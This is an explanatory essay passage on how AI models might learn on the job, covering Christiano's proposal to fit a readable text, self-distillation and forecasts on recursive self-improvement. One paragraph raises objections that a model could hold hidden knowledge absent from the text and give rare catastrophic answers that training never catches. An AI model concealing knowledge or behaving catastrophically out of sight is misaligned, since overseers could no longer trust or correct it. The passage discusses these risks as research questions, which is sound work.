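For example, a shop might have records of ten deliveries. Two came from the northern depot and were late, and eight came from elsewhere and were on time. One candidate text states that a fifth of all deliveries are late, and a person gives it a prior probability of 0.9. The other states that four fifths of deliveries from the northern depot are late and a twentieth of the rest are, and the person gives it a prior of 0.1. The first text scores log 0.9 + 2 log 0.2 + 8 log 0.8, or about −5.1. The second scores log 0.1 + 2 log 0.8 + 8 log 0.95, or about −3.2. The second text scores higher despite its lower prior. The person had to judge only the texts and single deliveries,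 not all the records at once.

It is hard to make the text rich enough. If *Z* is a few pages long, its predictions may be worse than those of someone who has practiced on *D* for years and those of an ordinary network trained on *D*. A richer *Z* might be a whole library, and to judge it people would need either amplification or a debate in which two models cite short passages from it to support opposing answers.

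*Z* might even need to be far longer than the model *f* itself. Christiano suggests that instead of writing the text out in full, people could have another model produce any part of it on request, unpacking a general statement into simpler ones until a person could read them. The search would then run over a compact set of numbers that determines what this model produces. The knowledge would be in numbers again, but people could ask for a readable version of any piece. Nelson and Winter's point that a full written account of the details can hide how they fit together would apply to those pieces too.

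Readers of the proposal objected that *f* might contain hidden knowledge that isn't in the text. Christiano replied that training wouldn't encourage this, because it rewards *f* only for predicting what a person would conclude from *Z*. Another objection was that *f* could perform well on average but give catastrophic answers too rarely for anyone to catch them in training. Christiano agreed that this problem remained and said the proposal was nowhere near a convincing argument that the method would work.

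A text fitted this way could contain local facts. It could also contain lessons from the system's own results if *D* included the outcomes of its decisions. New cases would add to the old ones because the search always scores *Z* against all the data. But the search would have to run again before the next task could benefit, so the method has the same delay as distillation unless people also edit the text by hand.

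### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training changes a model's weights during use, on material from its current work. One reason to do this is that contexts take a lot of memory. According to Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Llama 3 70B needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. A million-token context would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. In training, by contrast, the model stored less than a tenth of a bit per token. Training has to compress the data, and Patel thinks this helps a model find general patterns.

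The essay's main candidate for moving lessons into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. As in Snell and colleagues' method, the same model is both teacher and student. Here the teacher's extra context, *c*, is a whole working session, and the student has only a new task, *x*. The student attempts the task, and training makes each token it writes closer to what the teacher would have written at that point. A common objective is to minimize

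E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *q*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*, *x*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>))]

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the student's token at step *t*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is what it has written so far, *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the student gives that token, and *q* is the probability the teacher gives it. Suppose the session revealed that a calendar now uses "guests" instead of "attendees". If the student writes "attendees" with probability 0.9 and the teacher gives that word 0.02, the term is log 45, or about 3.8. Where the two probabilities agree, the term is zero, so training concentrates on the few tokens whose probability the session changed.

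The student learns from its own attempts rather than from text the teacher wrote, so training should disturb its other abilities less. The method requires no outside score, but it works only if the teacher learned the right lesson during the session. If the teacher's experience is out of date, training would put the error into the weights, where nobody could delete it as they could delete a line in a file.

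Patel also describes a more speculative method called dreaming, in which a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practice there. A program called EfficientZero already does something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. If it and a human novice each played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours, EfficientZero would probably beat the human afterward, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step of the real one.

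Repeated updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report on a podcast from September 2026, describes the experience of Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. He has found that a model starts losing general abilities after several hundred small updates for one company and one task, whether it is trained by imitation of examples or by on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its attempts, changes the weights less, so it preserves more of the old abilities but adds little new knowledge.

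Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls forgetting "totally curable" with a modified training method. Sutton and Javed argue that agents have to keep updating from experience because no agent or simulator can capture a world so much more complex than itself. They have founded a company to build such agents, so they stand to gain if they are right. O'Neill's experience also suggests that the cure is not yet in common use.

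Updating a model's weights during use could pass all four tests if forgetting were solved, because the model could learn a local fact from its own mistake and apply it to the next task without looking it up.

### What products did in 2026

Commercial products relied mostly on text. Coding agents such as Codex, Cursor and Claude Code have a command that replaces a long session with a summary, so work can continue in a shorter context. Other products keep a file about the user. An advertisement in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes Patel's team using Grok Bot, which draws on a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits to interviews. The advertisement shows what form the memory takes, but it is poor evidence of how well this works.

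Some companies also updated their models' weights using data from how people used their products. Cursor Tab, which suggests changes to code as a programmer types, learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. O'Neill said that Cursor tests a new version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours and releases it only if it has improved on an internal benchmark.

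Updates this frequent nearly remove the delay between a result and the next task. But everyone shares the updated model, so it learns what is common to millions of users and little about any one office. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no product that updated its weights differently for different users. A single session provides too little data for current training methods, though a person can learn plenty from it.

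Patel's essay sketches how this might change by the end of 2027. An agent would work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developers would distill what it learned into the base model. This resembles a round of iterated amplification, with a week of real work in place of the decomposition tree. The process would meet the test of learning from its own results, but what the agent learned on Monday would not reach the weights until the weekend.

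### How much the gap matters

AI researchers and commentators disagree about whether models need to learn on the job at all. In an essay published by Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel complained that models do not improve as people do, drawing on probably more than a hundred hours spent on tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Patel rated the models about five out of ten at each job. A model might begin to make good suggestions after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement lasted only for that session. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped.

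Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No set of notes would be good enough to teach someone this way. Summaries of coding sessions had a similar weakness. Claude Code would undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

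Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the comparison underestimates what developers can do. They can put hundreds of thousands of tokens into a context, give the model tools, and send the same "student" in again as often as they like. They could also give the model Patel's past edits, and record the reason for an improvement in a comment next to the code. With enough effort, Mowshowitz argued, developers could even program a robot to play the saxophone. In the later results on skills, carefully prepared instructions helped agents a great deal, as Mowshowitz expected, but people had to prepare them, which is the work Patel wanted to avoid.

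The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether human learning is so different from training. People mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. Greenblatt also thought ordinary training would make models good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that other weaknesses, such as confusion on long tasks, were limiting models on most useful work at the time.

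In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a biologist describes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replies that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel accepts this but notes that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains a hundred such details that change from day to day. Building a training process for each one would cost more than it saved. This is a good answer to Greenblatt's point about the podcast, though it would be weaker if agents could run the training themselves.

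The participants' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed. The first solution might be crude, with developers training the model again on recent work every week and later every day. In December Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a system that had it. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

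Patel had changed position by November 2026, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's success in mathematics, which came without anything like a human's ability to learn on the job. AI research also consists largely of problems whose results a computer can measure. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26 percent of the research and development work by August, up from under 1 percent in February.

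*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published later that month, still holds that models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness, and says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor." The new forecast adopts much of Kokotajlo's argument that AI systems good at narrow, measurable research would produce more capable successors, which would then learn as people do. The forecast therefore depends on the claim Patel had rejected eleven months earlier, that a system can help invent an ability it lacks.
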